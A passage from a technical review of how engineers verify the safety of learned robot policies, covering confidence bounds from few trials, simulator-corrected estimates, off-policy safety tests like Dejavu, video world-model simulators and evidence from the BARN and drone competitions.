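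Remonda and colleagues say that the car can still violate its safety envelope while it adapts. They tested the car on one track with one surface and no other cars. Eight successes in a row are also too few to show that it is reliable.

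## How can a policy be tested when real trials are few and risky?

A policy that does no harm in ten real trials may still be dangerous, and engineers can rarely run hundreds. They can learn more from a few real trials by combining them with many simulated ones. They can also judge a new policy from data collected with an older, safe policy, so the new one doesn't have to run on the robot until it has passed.

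### What a series of safe trials proves

If a policy fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that n safe trials leave open, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a policy completes ten trials without a failure, engineers can rule out failure rates above about 26% with 95% confidence, because a policy with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of ten safe trials. They can't rule out lower rates at that confidence.

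Ruling out a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. A policy with that failure rate would pass n independent trials in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 299.

| Trials, all without failure | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*Physical AI* gives a handy approximation, 3/n, which works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

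A good policy can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Engineers can allow one failure, but then they need 473 trials to rule out a 1% failure rate.

The standard formula for trials with some failures is the *Clopper–Pearson bound*. For example, one failure in 30 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 15%. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) revives a slightly tighter bound that needs as few trials as possible, and applies it to a camera-guided robot in new surroundings. *Physical AI* reports that with a bound of this kind, 38 successes in 50 trials guarantee a success rate of only about 64%.

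Comparing two policies takes even more trials. According to the same survey, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 independent trials of each policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What the count leaves out

Robot trials are often not independent. *Physical AI* warns that they may share a setup or an operator, or follow one another without a break. Suppose that engineers run 30 trials in each of ten buildings, and that the policy always fails in some kinds of building and never in others. If all 300 trials succeed, they seem to rule out a failure rate of 1%. But the engineers have sampled only ten buildings, so the policy could still fail in up to 26% of buildings.

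A count of failures also doesn't show how bad each one was. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, based on 100 test runs at a time, to put an upper limit on the chance that a run exceeds its cost budget. The paper points out that this doesn't limit the *average* cost, because a run slightly over budget counts the same as a disastrous one. It reports 75 such bounds and doesn't claim that they all hold at once. At 95% confidence each, three or four of the 75 could be wrong.

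All these bounds require engineers to run the policy whose safety is in doubt. If it is dangerous, they find out when it fails.

### Correcting the simulator with a few real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure a simulator's error on a small number of cases and use that to correct the results of many simulated trials. Their method, SureSim, applies a statistical technique called *prediction-powered inference*:

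estimate = average of f over all cases + average of (Y − f) over the paired cases

Here f is the result of a trial in the simulator, and Y is the result of the same trial on the real robot. The paired cases are the few trials that engineers run both ways, with the same object in the same position.

Suppose a policy fails in 4% of a very large set of simulated trials. Engineers pick 50 of those trials at random and repeat them on the real robot. In these 50, the simulated robot fails three times (6%) and the real one five times (10%). The simulated failure rate is 4 percentage points too low in this sample, so the estimated failure rate for the real robot is 4% + (10% − 6%) = 8%.

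The estimate is lower than the 10% from the real trials alone because the 50 cases seem harder than average. The simulated robot failed in 6% of them but in only 4% of all cases.

### Why the simulator has to be right case by case

The correction comes from only 50 cases, so it is subject to chance. How much depends on whether the simulator fails in the *same* cases as the robot. In the example, its three failures might all be among the robot's five, or they might all be in other cases:

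| Source of the estimate | Cases where simulator and robot disagree | Variance per case | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real trials only | – | 0.090 | 4.2 points |
| Simulator fails in three of the robot's five cases | 2 | 0.038 | 2.8 points |
| Simulator fails in three other cases | 8 | 0.158 | 5.6 points |

The estimate is 8% with either simulator, but the simulator that fails in the wrong cases makes it less reliable than ignoring simulation, even though its overall failure rate is the same. A larger simulated set doesn't help, because the error comes from the paired trials.

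In general, simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. If both sets of results are equally spread out, their correlation has to be above 0.5.

### SureSim on a real arm

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a Franka Panda arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and built a simulated copy of the workspace. One of the two policies they tested had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and had to do the same with other objects. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model, which they had trained further on seven objects.

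Each estimate used 60 paired cases and up to 700 extra simulated cases for the tomato policy, or about 2,100 for π₀. For the tomato policy, a case was one object tried in five positions, so 60 cases meant 300 real attempts. The random draw of 60 cases was repeated 100 times to see how much the results depended on chance.

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
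|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, SureSim reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching that width with real trials alone would have taken about 80 cases.

To get this much correlation, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in simulation and in the real trials, and for each real position they averaged 20 simulated attempts from points within a 2 cm square. A single simulated attempt predicts the real result poorly because a tiny difference in position can decide whether a grasp succeeds.

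The test most relevant to safety is the one in which simulation saved no real trials. With the hardest position left out, π₀ averaged 98% on the real robot, and the simulator couldn't predict the few attempts that went wrong. Engineers most want to avoid real trials when a policy is nearly safe enough to use, but such a policy also fails rarely, so simulation may help least at that stage.

SureSim has been shown to save real trials only when measuring task performance. Its scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task and did not count unsafe events. The mathematics works for any score with known limits, including a measure of unsafe events, but the savings would then depend on whether the simulator predicts which individual trials end in collisions.

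The method also assumes that the extra simulated cases come from the same mix as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had to take their extra objects from an existing library, and in simulation π₀ scored 0.77 on those objects and 0.82 on copies of the real ones. SureSim adjusts for that gap as if the real cases were easy, which lowers the estimate from the real average of 0.83 to about 0.78. The lower estimate is right for the library's mix of objects but too low for the original 120.

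### Other tests of the same idea

*Sim2Val* (2025) also uses paired trials, for self-driving cars and four-legged robots, but adjusts the size of the correction to how closely simulated and real results correlate. Its technique, *control variates*, multiplies the correction by a weight. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate in the earlier example would be 10% − 0.5 × (6% − 4%) = 9%. If simulated and real results are uncorrelated, the ideal weight is zero and the estimate uses only the real trials.

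Engineers have to estimate the weight and the remaining error from the same few trials, so Badithela and colleagues don't consider the resulting confidence intervals trustworthy for small samples. When they compared two simulators, the intervals sometimes became less reliable as they added simulated trials.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, tested a correction like SureSim's on a Franka arm that had to grasp a letter-shaped object. They used three sets of 20 paired trials and 1,000 extra simulated trials, then compared the estimates with the results of 300 real trials. For the policy π₀.₅, the 300 trials gave a success rate of 65%. The real trials in the three sets gave 75%, 55% and 75% on their own, and the corrected estimates were 70%, 66% and 71%.

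The corrected estimates are much closer together, but that may be luck. The simulator and the robot gave different results in 19 of the 60 paired trials, so the differences have a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real results. By the rule above, the correction should have made the estimates more variable. Three sets are too few to show whether the correction reduces the variation. This test, too, measured only task success.

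### Judging a new policy from an old one's data

To avoid running an unproven policy at all, engineers can use *importance weighting*. They record a safe baseline policy on the real robot, then count each recorded action more or less heavily, depending on how much more or less often the new policy would take it:

weight = new policy's probability of the action / baseline policy's probability of the action

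Suppose that a delivery robot makes one decision per run, to drive fast or slowly. The baseline policy drives fast 20% of the time, and a candidate to replace it would drive fast 40% of the time. After 100 runs under the baseline policy, the records show:

| | Runs | Near-collisions | Weight | Weighted near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 4 | 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 | 8 |
| Slow | 80 | 2 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 | 1.5 |

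The baseline policy had 6 near-collisions in 100 runs. The estimate for the candidate, which has never driven the robot, is 9.5 per 100 runs. This calculation doesn't use a simulator, so simulator errors can't distort it.

The baseline policy has to choose its actions partly at random. If it never drove fast, the records would contain no data on driving fast, and no weighting of the records could make up for that.

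When a run has many decisions, the weight for a cost at step t is the product of the weights of all actions up to that step. For a candidate that drives fast 40% of the time, each fast choice has a weight of 2, so a run with ten fast choices in a row counts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times. One such run can outweigh all the others, so although the estimate is right on average, it can be far off in any one batch. If the candidate drives fast only 22% of the time, each fast choice has a weight of 1.1, and ten of them have a combined weight of 2.6.

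### High-confidence policy improvement

Chance can make an estimate too low, so an estimate alone isn't enough to approve a policy. *High-confidence policy improvement* (HCPI), introduced by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh in 2015, adds a confidence bound. It uses part of the recorded data to propose a candidate and the rest to test it, and deploys the candidate only if the bound passes a threshold. The guarantee, as stated in *Hi-CoLA* (2026), a paper on flexible transit routes, is that the chance of the new policy performing worse than the baseline is no higher than a tolerance δ. The same test works for safety if the threshold is a cost budget.

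The guarantee covers one test at a time. If δ is 7.5%, the limits on the chance of error add up to more than 100% after 14 tests, so they no longer guarantee anything about the tests as a group. Engineers also have to decide in advance how much data each test will use, because recalculating an ordinary 95% bound after every batch gives a policy many chances to pass by luck.

Dejavu, which Rohan Tangri and Jan-Peter Calliess describe in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (November 2026), removes both restrictions. It trains its candidates in simulation and tests them on runs of the baseline policy in what they call *production*, the environment where the policy will be used:

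1. Train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline policy, then stop changing it.
2. Apply importance weighting to the recorded runs and calculate an upper limit on the candidate's average cost.
3. If the limit is within the budget, the candidate becomes the new baseline policy and the recording starts afresh.
4. If not, record more runs with the old baseline policy and check again, until the candidate passes, has little prospect of passing or reaches a maximum number of runs.
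5. After a refusal, train another candidate and test it on the same recorded runs.

The promotion rule in step 3 is:

upper limit on cost + allowance for costs after the recording ends ≤ budget

Engineers must not use the test runs to train the candidate policy or correct the simulator. A poor simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, but candidates trained with it will often fail the test.

### A limit that engineers can check at any time

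Dejavu gets its upper limit from an imaginary bet. Rescale the weighted cost of a run so that it lies between 0 and 1, and call it Y. To test a possible average m, imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the true average is lower than m. Each run multiplies the gambler's money by:

1 + λ(m − Y)

Here λ is the size of the stake, which the gambler chooses before seeing the run. The gambler makes money on a run with a cost below m and loses money on one with a cost above m. If the true average is m or more, the gambler can't expect to make a profit. The chance of the money *ever* reaching £(1/α) is then at most α, by *Ville's inequality*, a theorem from 1939. With α set at 5%, engineers can reject m with 95% confidence if the money reaches £20. The upper limit is the highest m that they haven't yet rejected.

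Suppose that m is 0.1 and that each run has a cost of 0 if it is safe and 1 if it fails. With the largest possible stake, each safe run multiplies the gambler's money by 1.11, so the money passes £20 after 29 safe runs. The formula at the start of this section also gives 29 runs for ruling out a 10% failure rate. But with that stake, a single failure would lose everything. Dejavu stakes at most half as much. At half the largest stake, a failure halves the money, and the gambler needs 56 safe runs to pass £20, or 70 runs if one of them fails.

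The word "ever" is what lets engineers check the result after each batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

### One error allowance for endless updates

A robot that keeps improving needs a new test for every candidate policy, and each test may pass an unsafe policy by mistake. Tangri and Calliess limit the total chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy to 10%. They reserve 2.5% for the possibility that the first baseline policy was unsafe and divide the other 7.5% among all later tests.

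The 7.5% can be divided among an unlimited number of tests if they get 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on of it, because these fractions add up to 1. The first test may then have a 3.75% chance of error, the second 1.25% and the tenth 0.07%. But a smaller share makes a test harder to pass, so eventually almost no update would pass.

Dejavu slows this decline by passing a test's share on to later tests whenever the test approves a candidate. The share is still available if the approved policy is safe, because no mistake has occurred, and if the policy is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed and a second failure can't make it worse. Dejavu also holds back part of each share for retests after a refusal, so its first test gets 1.9% instead of 3.75%. If every candidate passes, the share per test rises towards 4.8% instead of shrinking to zero.

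### Results in three software environments

In Tangri and Calliess's experiments, both the "simulation" and the "production" environments were software, and the production version differed from the simulation in ways they chose:

- In a running task, a simulated two-legged runner incurred a cost whenever it exceeded a speed limit. Its motors were 10–30% stronger in production.
- In a navigation task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering 16 hazard areas. In production, it had similar changes to its motors and also responded one step late.
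- In a grid game, the player had to cross a frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. Its moves were less reliable in production.

They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds and compared Dejavu with three other methods:

| Method | How it updates the policy | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | trains in simulation, then tests on production data | within its 10% allowance | highest of the safe methods |
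| SPiDR | trains in simulation, deploys without a test | safe | lower than Dejavu |
| HCPI | trains and tests on production data | safe | hardly improved |
| CPO | learns directly in production | often over budget | highest |

CPO, or constrained policy optimisation, limits how far each update can exceed the budget but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

The comparison with SPiDR is less one-sided than it looks in the table. SPiDR used no production data for training, while Dejavu used millions of steps. But SPiDR's pessimism penalty had to be set to the right strength. Tangri and Calliess chose that strength separately for each task by trying four or five values in production, with three seeds each, and didn't count those trials as data. Dejavu used the same main settings in all three tasks.

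Twenty seeds are too few to confirm the 10% allowance. Even if none had deployed an unsafe policy, the formula for safe trials would still allow a rate of up to 14%. The claim therefore depends on the proof, which relies on several assumptions.

### What Dejavu needs in order to work

Dejavu needs a lot of data. In the running task, it used an average of 9.6 million production steps per seed. A robot making 50 decisions a second would need about 53 hours to collect that much, spread over more than 9,000 separate runs, with the baseline policy in control throughout.

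Much of the data is needed to rule out extreme costs that hardly ever occur. In the running task, the largest weighted cost possible for a single run is about 272, while the budget is 5. The betting test has to be scaled to cover that whole range, so each safe run adds very little evidence that the candidate is safe. Tangri and Calliess give a formula for the smallest average number of runs that a candidate needs to pass. For the first test in this task, it gives about 2,100 runs if the candidate's true cost is 4, and about 700 if it is 2. Each test allowed at most 1,024 runs, so a safe candidate that uses most of its budget will usually fail.

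Candidates also have to stay close to the baseline policy, or the weights become too large. Dejavu penalises differences from the baseline during training, so it improves the policy in small steps. A completely new way of moving would be almost impossible to approve, because the baseline policy's records would contain hardly any examples of it.

Even with small steps, some weights grow large, so Dejavu *clips* them, which means that it replaces any weight above about 2.7 with 2.7. This makes the candidate look safer than it is, because some costs count for less than they should. The proof assumes that no weight ever reaches the limit, but in all three tasks some did. Tangri and Calliess report how much of the total weight remained after clipping, and they prove a limit on the cost that clipping can hide. If clipping removes the same share at every step, that limit works out as follows:

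| Task | Budget | Weight remaining | Most cost that clipping could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 5 | 80% | about 20 |
| Navigation | 8 | 92% | about 8 |
| Frozen lake | 1.4 | 98% | about 1.3 |

These are worst cases, which assume that every clipped step has the highest possible cost. Separate test runs of the deployed policies found no such problem. But for the running task in particular, the evidence that the results are safe comes from those test runs, not from the theorem. On a real robot, engineers would have to run the new policy to make the same check.

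The proof also assumes that runs are independent, start from the same range of situations and happen under unchanging conditions. A delivery robot that works all day without a reset doesn't produce independent runs. If its brakes wear or winter makes the pavements icy, a policy can pass a test based on summer records even though it is no longer safe. Tangri and Calliess list continuous operation and changing conditions as future work.

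## Do safety results from simulation hold on real robots?

Safety results from simulation sometimes hold on real robots, but few researchers have counted the same unsafe events in both settings. There is more evidence for the weaker claim that a good simulator can identify which of several policies performs a task best. Such a simulator can still give a badly wrong estimate of how often that policy causes harm.

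### Ranking, rate and hazards

Suppose engineers test four policies in a simulator and then on a real robot, with enough trials to rule out luck:

| Policy | Simulated failure rate | Real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1% |
| B | 0.2% | 2% |
| C | 0.5% | 5% |
| D | 1.0% | 10% |

The simulator ranks the policies correctly, and the correlation between simulated and real failure rates is 1. But every real failure rate is ten times the simulated one. If the engineers accept a failure rate of up to 1%, all four policies pass in simulation but only policy A passes in reality. At 1,000 runs a day, even policy A fails ten times a day in reality, compared with once in simulation.

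Engineers can't detect this error from the correlation, which stays the same when all the values in a column are ten times too small. A high correlation therefore helps them choose between policies, but not decide whether the chosen policy is safe enough to use.

A simulator that predicts the right failure rate can still mislead engineers if it gets the type of failure wrong. If all of a policy's simulated failures are dropped cups, but a tenth of its real failures are trapped fingers, engineers who rely on the simulator won't know that the gripper needs a guard.

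Each of these claims needs its own evidence. To check a ranking, engineers can run several policies both in simulation and on real robots. To check a failure rate, they have to count real failures, which takes hundreds of trials if failures are rare. To check whether a simulator finds the hazards that matter, they have to search for hazards on the real robot and see how many the simulator missed.

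### Google DeepMind's video simulator

Some recent simulators are *world models*, neural networks that predict what a robot's cameras will see next. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained Google DeepMind's video generator, Veo 2, on robot data. The model starts from one real image per camera. The policy chooses the robot's next movements, the model generates the images that should follow, and the policy responds to those images, in a loop that continues for eight seconds. Researchers don't have to build 3D models of the objects or measure their friction.

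The study tested eight versions of a policy that follows written instructions, on a two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting grapes in a box and a snack bar in a lunch bag. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, and people marked each real or generated run as a success or a failure.

Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction in familiar surroundings, the model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose roughly in line with the real ones. Choromanski and colleagues then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and rebuilt those scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would reduce success least and the unfamiliar objects most. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

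That correlation comes from only four points, one for each kind of change. With so few points, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time.

The study also reports a *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) of 0.06 for the same comparison, where 0 is a perfect ranking. For each policy or condition, researchers find the pairs including it that the simulator puts in the wrong order and take the largest gap in real success rate among them. The MMRV is the average of those gaps.

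A low MMRV is weak evidence that a simulator can rank policies by their risk of rare accidents. Suppose three policies have real failure rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, and a simulator ranks them in reverse order. The largest gaps between each policy and one it is misranked against are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, so the MMRV is only about 0.008. That looks much better than 0.06, but an engineer who trusted the simulator would choose the most dangerous policy.

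The model also predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. A simulator that underestimates success can also underestimate harm, because a robot that fails at its task more often may do less harm. Suppose a real robot lifts a cup in 80 of 100 attempts and spills 5% of the cups it lifts, which makes four spills. If the simulated robot lifts only 50 cups and spills the same share, the simulator predicts 2.5 spills.

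### Unsafe behaviour found in generated video

In the Veo study, Choromanski and colleagues used safety tests to find hazards, not to measure a rate. They generated scenes with a hazard, such as a knife, a hot object or a person within reach. They used a language model to keep only scenes where the danger depended on both the image and the instruction, and the instruction left room for a mistake. They then ran the best policy in those scenes.

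Choromanski and colleagues used props to recreate two simulated situations in which a robot had acted unsafely, and the real robot acted in the same unsafe way. In one simulation, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. In the other, it was told to close a laptop and did so with a pair of scissors still inside, which could break the screen.

Simulation can reveal real hazards even if the simulator's failure rates are wrong. When a real robot repeats a mistake first seen in simulation, engineers know that the hazard exists, and they have found it without putting anyone's hand at risk.

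However, the study did not measure how many hazards the video model missed. To estimate this, researchers would have to search for unsafe behaviour on the real robot without using the model's predictions, then check how many of the hazards they found the model had predicted. The study also does not report what share of the predicted hazards failed to appear on the robot.

The simulated tests probably miss some hazards. Choromanski and colleagues say the model has trouble with contact, especially when objects are small, and they show a video in which an object appears from nowhere. Eight seconds is also too short to show harm that happens a minute after a mistake. Force is hard to judge, because a gripper pressing at 10 newtons can look almost the same on video as one pressing at 40. The language model that selects the scenes can only select dangers it recognises.

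Choromanski and colleagues suggest running many tests generated by a video model and a few careful tests on hardware. That is a sensible way to find hazards, but passing the generated tests doesn't show that a policy is safe.

### Simulators that score skill, not harm

Newer world models are faster and more accurate, but researchers still test them mainly on task success. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared eight policies' scores in generated video with their scores on RoboArena, a public leaderboard of real robot trials. Over 4,186 generated runs, the correlation was 0.989 between the two sets of scores and 0.970 between the rankings. The comparison took about 100 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

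A language model that can interpret images scored each 30-second run from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. The scoring works well for comparing skill, but would miss many kinds of harm:

- The judge sees one frame per second, so a collision that lasts 0.3 seconds has only about a 30% chance of appearing in any frame.
- The judge scores the two halves of a run separately, and the run gets the higher score. If the robot completes the task in the first half, the judge never sees the second.
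- A robot gets full marks for moving the right object to the right place, whatever else it knocks over on the way.
- If the video breaks down when the gripper touches the object, the run can still earn 3 points. This is fair to the policy, which didn't cause the error, but contact is also when harm is most likely.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images so that the robots appeared to be in places such as a mine, a spacecraft or an operating room. The resulting scores correlated at 0.970 with the leaderboard, which they take as a sign that the method could help test policies safely before use in such places. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary surroundings, and they ran no real trials in mines or operating rooms. A world model that ignored the new surroundings would also have produced a high correlation.

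In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the more ambitious goal of a world model that preserves a policy's "risk profile" as well as its ranking and success rate, but they measured task outcomes. They joined 324,000 short generated clips into complete runs of 20 to 30 clips, and people scored each run from 0 to 3 by comparing it with the real one. A run with the right outcome can score 2 even if its collisions are physically unrealistic.

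Ma and colleagues also tried an automatic measure of how realistic the contact looks, including force and friction. Its correlation with the human scores was −0.11, so it couldn't identify the better world models. They attribute this to current vision-language models being unable to judge physics reliably. They found a similar problem with measures of visual stability. A video in which nothing moved scored high on these measures, and such a video would also show no safety violations.

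The main result is a 14.9% improvement over a leading general-purpose video model on an average of six measures of the video, such as image quality and how closely the arm follows its recorded path. This doesn't mean that predictions of success or accidents were 14.9% more accurate.

In a separate four-task test, GigaWorld-1 predicted real success rates more closely than three competing models, which often overestimated them. Veo underestimated them, so engineers can't apply the same correction to every world model. Ma and colleagues say that video models still predict too few failures involving contact, and that their benchmark doesn't fully cover safety-critical uses.

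### Collisions on the BARN obstacle courses

Robot competitions provide more direct evidence about safety, because organisers test the same teams in simulation and on hardware and publish the failures. In the BARN Challenge, a small wheeled robot must cross a field of fixed obstacles as fast as possible without touching any. The robot has a laser scanner and a top speed of 2 m/s.

*Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the third contest. The organisers ran each entry ten times on each of 50 simulated courses that the teams had not seen. The top four teams then brought their software to a conference centre in Yokohama, where they had five timed attempts at each of three courses made of cardboard boxes.

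In simulation, a run scored 0 if the robot collided or didn't reach the goal, and between 0.125 and 0.5, depending on speed, if it succeeded. We can therefore calculate the highest failure rate consistent with each team's average score. The winner averaged 0.4762, so it must have succeeded in at least 0.4762/0.5 = 95.2% of its runs.

| Team | Simulated score | Simulated failure rate | Real failures |
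|---|---|---|---|
| LiCS-KI | 0.4762 | at most 4.8% | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| AIMS | 0.4723 | at most 5.5% | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| EIT-NUS | 0.3795 | at most 24.1% | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| MLDA_EEE | 0.2476 | at most 50.5% | 10 of 15 (67%) |

Every team had a higher failure rate on the real courses than in simulation. The real rate was at least 7 times the simulated rate for LiCS-KI and at least 12 times for AIMS.

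The simulator ranked the eventual winner first, but its ranking of the other teams was less accurate. MLDA_EEE came last in simulation, then had as many successful real runs as AIMS and five more than EIT-NUS. Compared with the real success rates, the simulated ranking has an MMRV of about 0.17. The mismatch may be partly because the simulated score combines safety with speed. MLDA_EEE's robot averaged 72 seconds on the first real course, compared with the winner's 30, so it may have scored badly in simulation for being slow, without hitting much.

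Speed didn't transfer reliably either. LiCS-KI and AIMS had almost the same score in simulation, which means both drove at close to half the top speed or faster. But on the first real course, AIMS took three times as long as LiCS-KI.

These differences reflect more than the sim-to-real gap. The organisers had deliberately made the real courses harder than in the previous year, with sharper turns and only a few centimetres of clearance. AIMS may have had a software bug caused by a mismatch in sensor data size. MLDA_EEE adjusted its settings during the real runs.

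For the real courses, the winning team also added a simple shield to its policy, a neural network that had learned in simulation to copy the previous year's winning controller. The shield calculated the area the robot was about to drive through, and if that area contained an obstacle, the robot slowed down, turned on the spot or backed away. The policy and shield together worked on two of the three courses, but the contest doesn't show how safe the policy would have been by itself.

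The 15 trials per team also provide less information than 15 independent trials would, because repeated attempts at a course often had the same result. All five attempts matched in eight of the 12 combinations of team and course. LiCS-KI, for example, succeeded in all ten attempts at the first two courses and failed all five at the last. A sixth attempt at each course would have added little, but a fourth course might have changed the ranking.

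The other contests support the same conclusion. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2023) reports that the winner of the 2023 contest failed only three of its 15 real trials. But one of the six teams couldn't travel, so the organisers ran its simulation entry on the real robot without any adjustment on site. It completed no trials, which the organisers said they had expected. After the first contest, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022) concluded that driving through such tight spaces was still far from solved.

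### A drone contest with a closely matched simulator

The organisers of a safe robot learning competition at the 2022 IROS robotics conference tried to make the gap between simulation and reality as small as possible. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the event, in which teams wrote software to fly a very small drone through a series of gates. The drone's mass could differ from the expected value, and the software received a gate's exact position only when the drone was less than half a metre away. A flight counted as complete only if the drone hit nothing and broke no other limits, such as the edge of the flying area.

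The simulator ran the drone's own control software, so teams could move their code to the real drone without changing it. In the laboratory, a motion-capture system measured each obstacle's position before the flight.

To check how closely the simulation matched real flight, the organisers wrote seven test controllers and flew each one 30 times on real drones. On average, the real flight path was less than 5 cm from the simulated one, on routes from under 2 m to over 10 m long.

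That is a close match, but it is an average distance, not a collision rate. Suppose a drone is 3 cm from its simulated path for 95% of a flight and 40 cm away for the other 5%, during one sharp turn. The average is 4.85 cm, but the drone may hit a post 20 cm to the side of its simulated path in that turn.

Teetaert and colleagues also identify a difference between simulation and real flight that the shared software didn't remove. The contest had no strict limit on computing time, so software that needed long calculations could do better than average in simulation, where the simulator can pause until a calculation finishes. That software transferred less well to real drones, which keep moving during the calculation.

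### Where safety held and where it did not

Researchers have since tested learned policies with a cost budget or a shield on real robots. The table compares the 2024 BARN winner with results from earlier sections for He and colleagues' shielded four-legged robot and the two robots on which As and colleagues compared SPiDR with plain domain randomisation.

| Robot and method | Unsafe event | In simulation | On the real robot | Real trials |
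|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, BARN winner | collision or goal not reached | at most 4.8% | 33% | 15 |
| Go1, with shield | collision | 5.7% | at most 10% | 30 |
| Race car, plain domain randomisation | energy of crashes | within budget | over budget | 5 |
| Race car, SPiDR | energy of crashes | within budget | within budget | 5 |
| Go1, plain domain randomisation | joints near their limits | within budget | over budget | 10 |
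| Go1, SPiDR | joints near their limits | within budget | within budget | 10 |

The "at most 10%" collision rate for the shielded Go1 is based on at most three failures in 30 trials, and some of those failures may not have been collisions. This result is compatible with the simulated rate of 5.7%, but also with a true rate of up to about 24% at 95% confidence, so the test doesn't confirm that the simulator was accurate.

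Safety seems to hold best when the robot has a margin larger than the simulator's errors. The strongest evidence is the comparison by As and colleagues, because the robot, task and budget were the same for both methods, and only SPiDR added a margin. The BARN courses left almost no margin. A robot with 3 cm of clearance on each side hits a box if it drifts by 5 cm, though the same drift would be harmless in an open room.

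Running the same software on the real robot as in simulation, with the same sensor data, also seems to help. The drone organisers designed their contest around this, while a mismatch in sensor data may have caused most of AIMS's runs to fail. Training across varied physics won't prevent such mistakes, because they don't come from friction or motor delay.

Many of the successful robots had also been adjusted using real data. BARN teams had 20 minutes to set up their robots on each real course. SOOPER's race car updated its model from real driving, and the puck-shooting arm of Kaushik and colleagues updated its safety scores after each shot. These successes are good evidence for using simulation together with real tests, but weaker evidence that safety measured in simulation carries over to real robots by itself.

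These explanations are hard to separate because the robots also differed in their tasks, speeds and definitions of safety. A useful experiment would run one policy on one robot and change only the clearance, or only the sensor accuracy, until safety in simulation stopped predicting safety in reality.

### What the published tests leave out

Published results may make robots look safer than they are, because laboratories are more likely to write up methods that worked. Suppose that 20 laboratories each run five trials of a policy with a true failure rate of 20%. The chance that all five trials are safe is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so about seven laboratories will see no failures. If only those seven publish, readers will find 35 trials without a failure. That would seem to rule out a failure rate above about 8%, which is less than half the true rate.

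Nobody knows how large this effect is in robotics. Competitions reduce it, because the organisers choose the courses and report every finalist. EIT-NUS failed all 15 of its trials, and the result was reported because the team had entered a competition. A laboratory with the same result might have kept working until it had something better to report. But only teams with good simulated scores reach the final, so the results don't show how policies with poor simulated scores would have done on the real robot.

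Researchers also controlled the surroundings in these tests. The BARN obstacles were cardboard boxes that didn't move, the drone flew in a motion-capture laboratory, and the Veo study used props in place of real dangers. These precautions are sensible, but they limited the tests to hazards the researchers had thought of. A child running into the robot's path, or a brake worn after six months of use, is less likely to appear in either the simulator or the laboratory. If both leave out the same hazard, their results can match exactly and still be wrong about how safe the robot is.

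The evidence is also limited by what the tests measured. In the SPiDR tests, the Go1's budget covered only its joint positions, so the robot could have stayed within it and still walked into a person.

Kim and colleagues separate safety evidence into formal guarantees, statistical support and results from individual tests. Most of the hardware results in this section are individual tests with five to 30 trials. For robots that handle objects, Kim and colleagues find a shortage of benchmarks that measure safety, and their topics for future research include evidence that safety transfers from simulation to reality.

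## How much performance does caution cost?

Caution lowers a robot's performance when the robot has to give up something useful to prevent harm. It can also lower performance without making the robot safer, because a slow policy isn't necessarily a safe one. To tell the two cases apart, engineers have to measure both task performance and unsafe events at several levels of caution.

### The safety-performance frontier

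Engineers can plot each policy on a graph with task performance on one axis and unsafe events on the other. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *safety-performance frontier*. A robot on the frontier can gain performance only by accepting more unsafe events, while a robot off it could improve on one measure without getting worse on the other.

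*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* compares five training methods on a navigation task with a cost budget of 10. The training worlds and the 64 new test worlds were all simulated.

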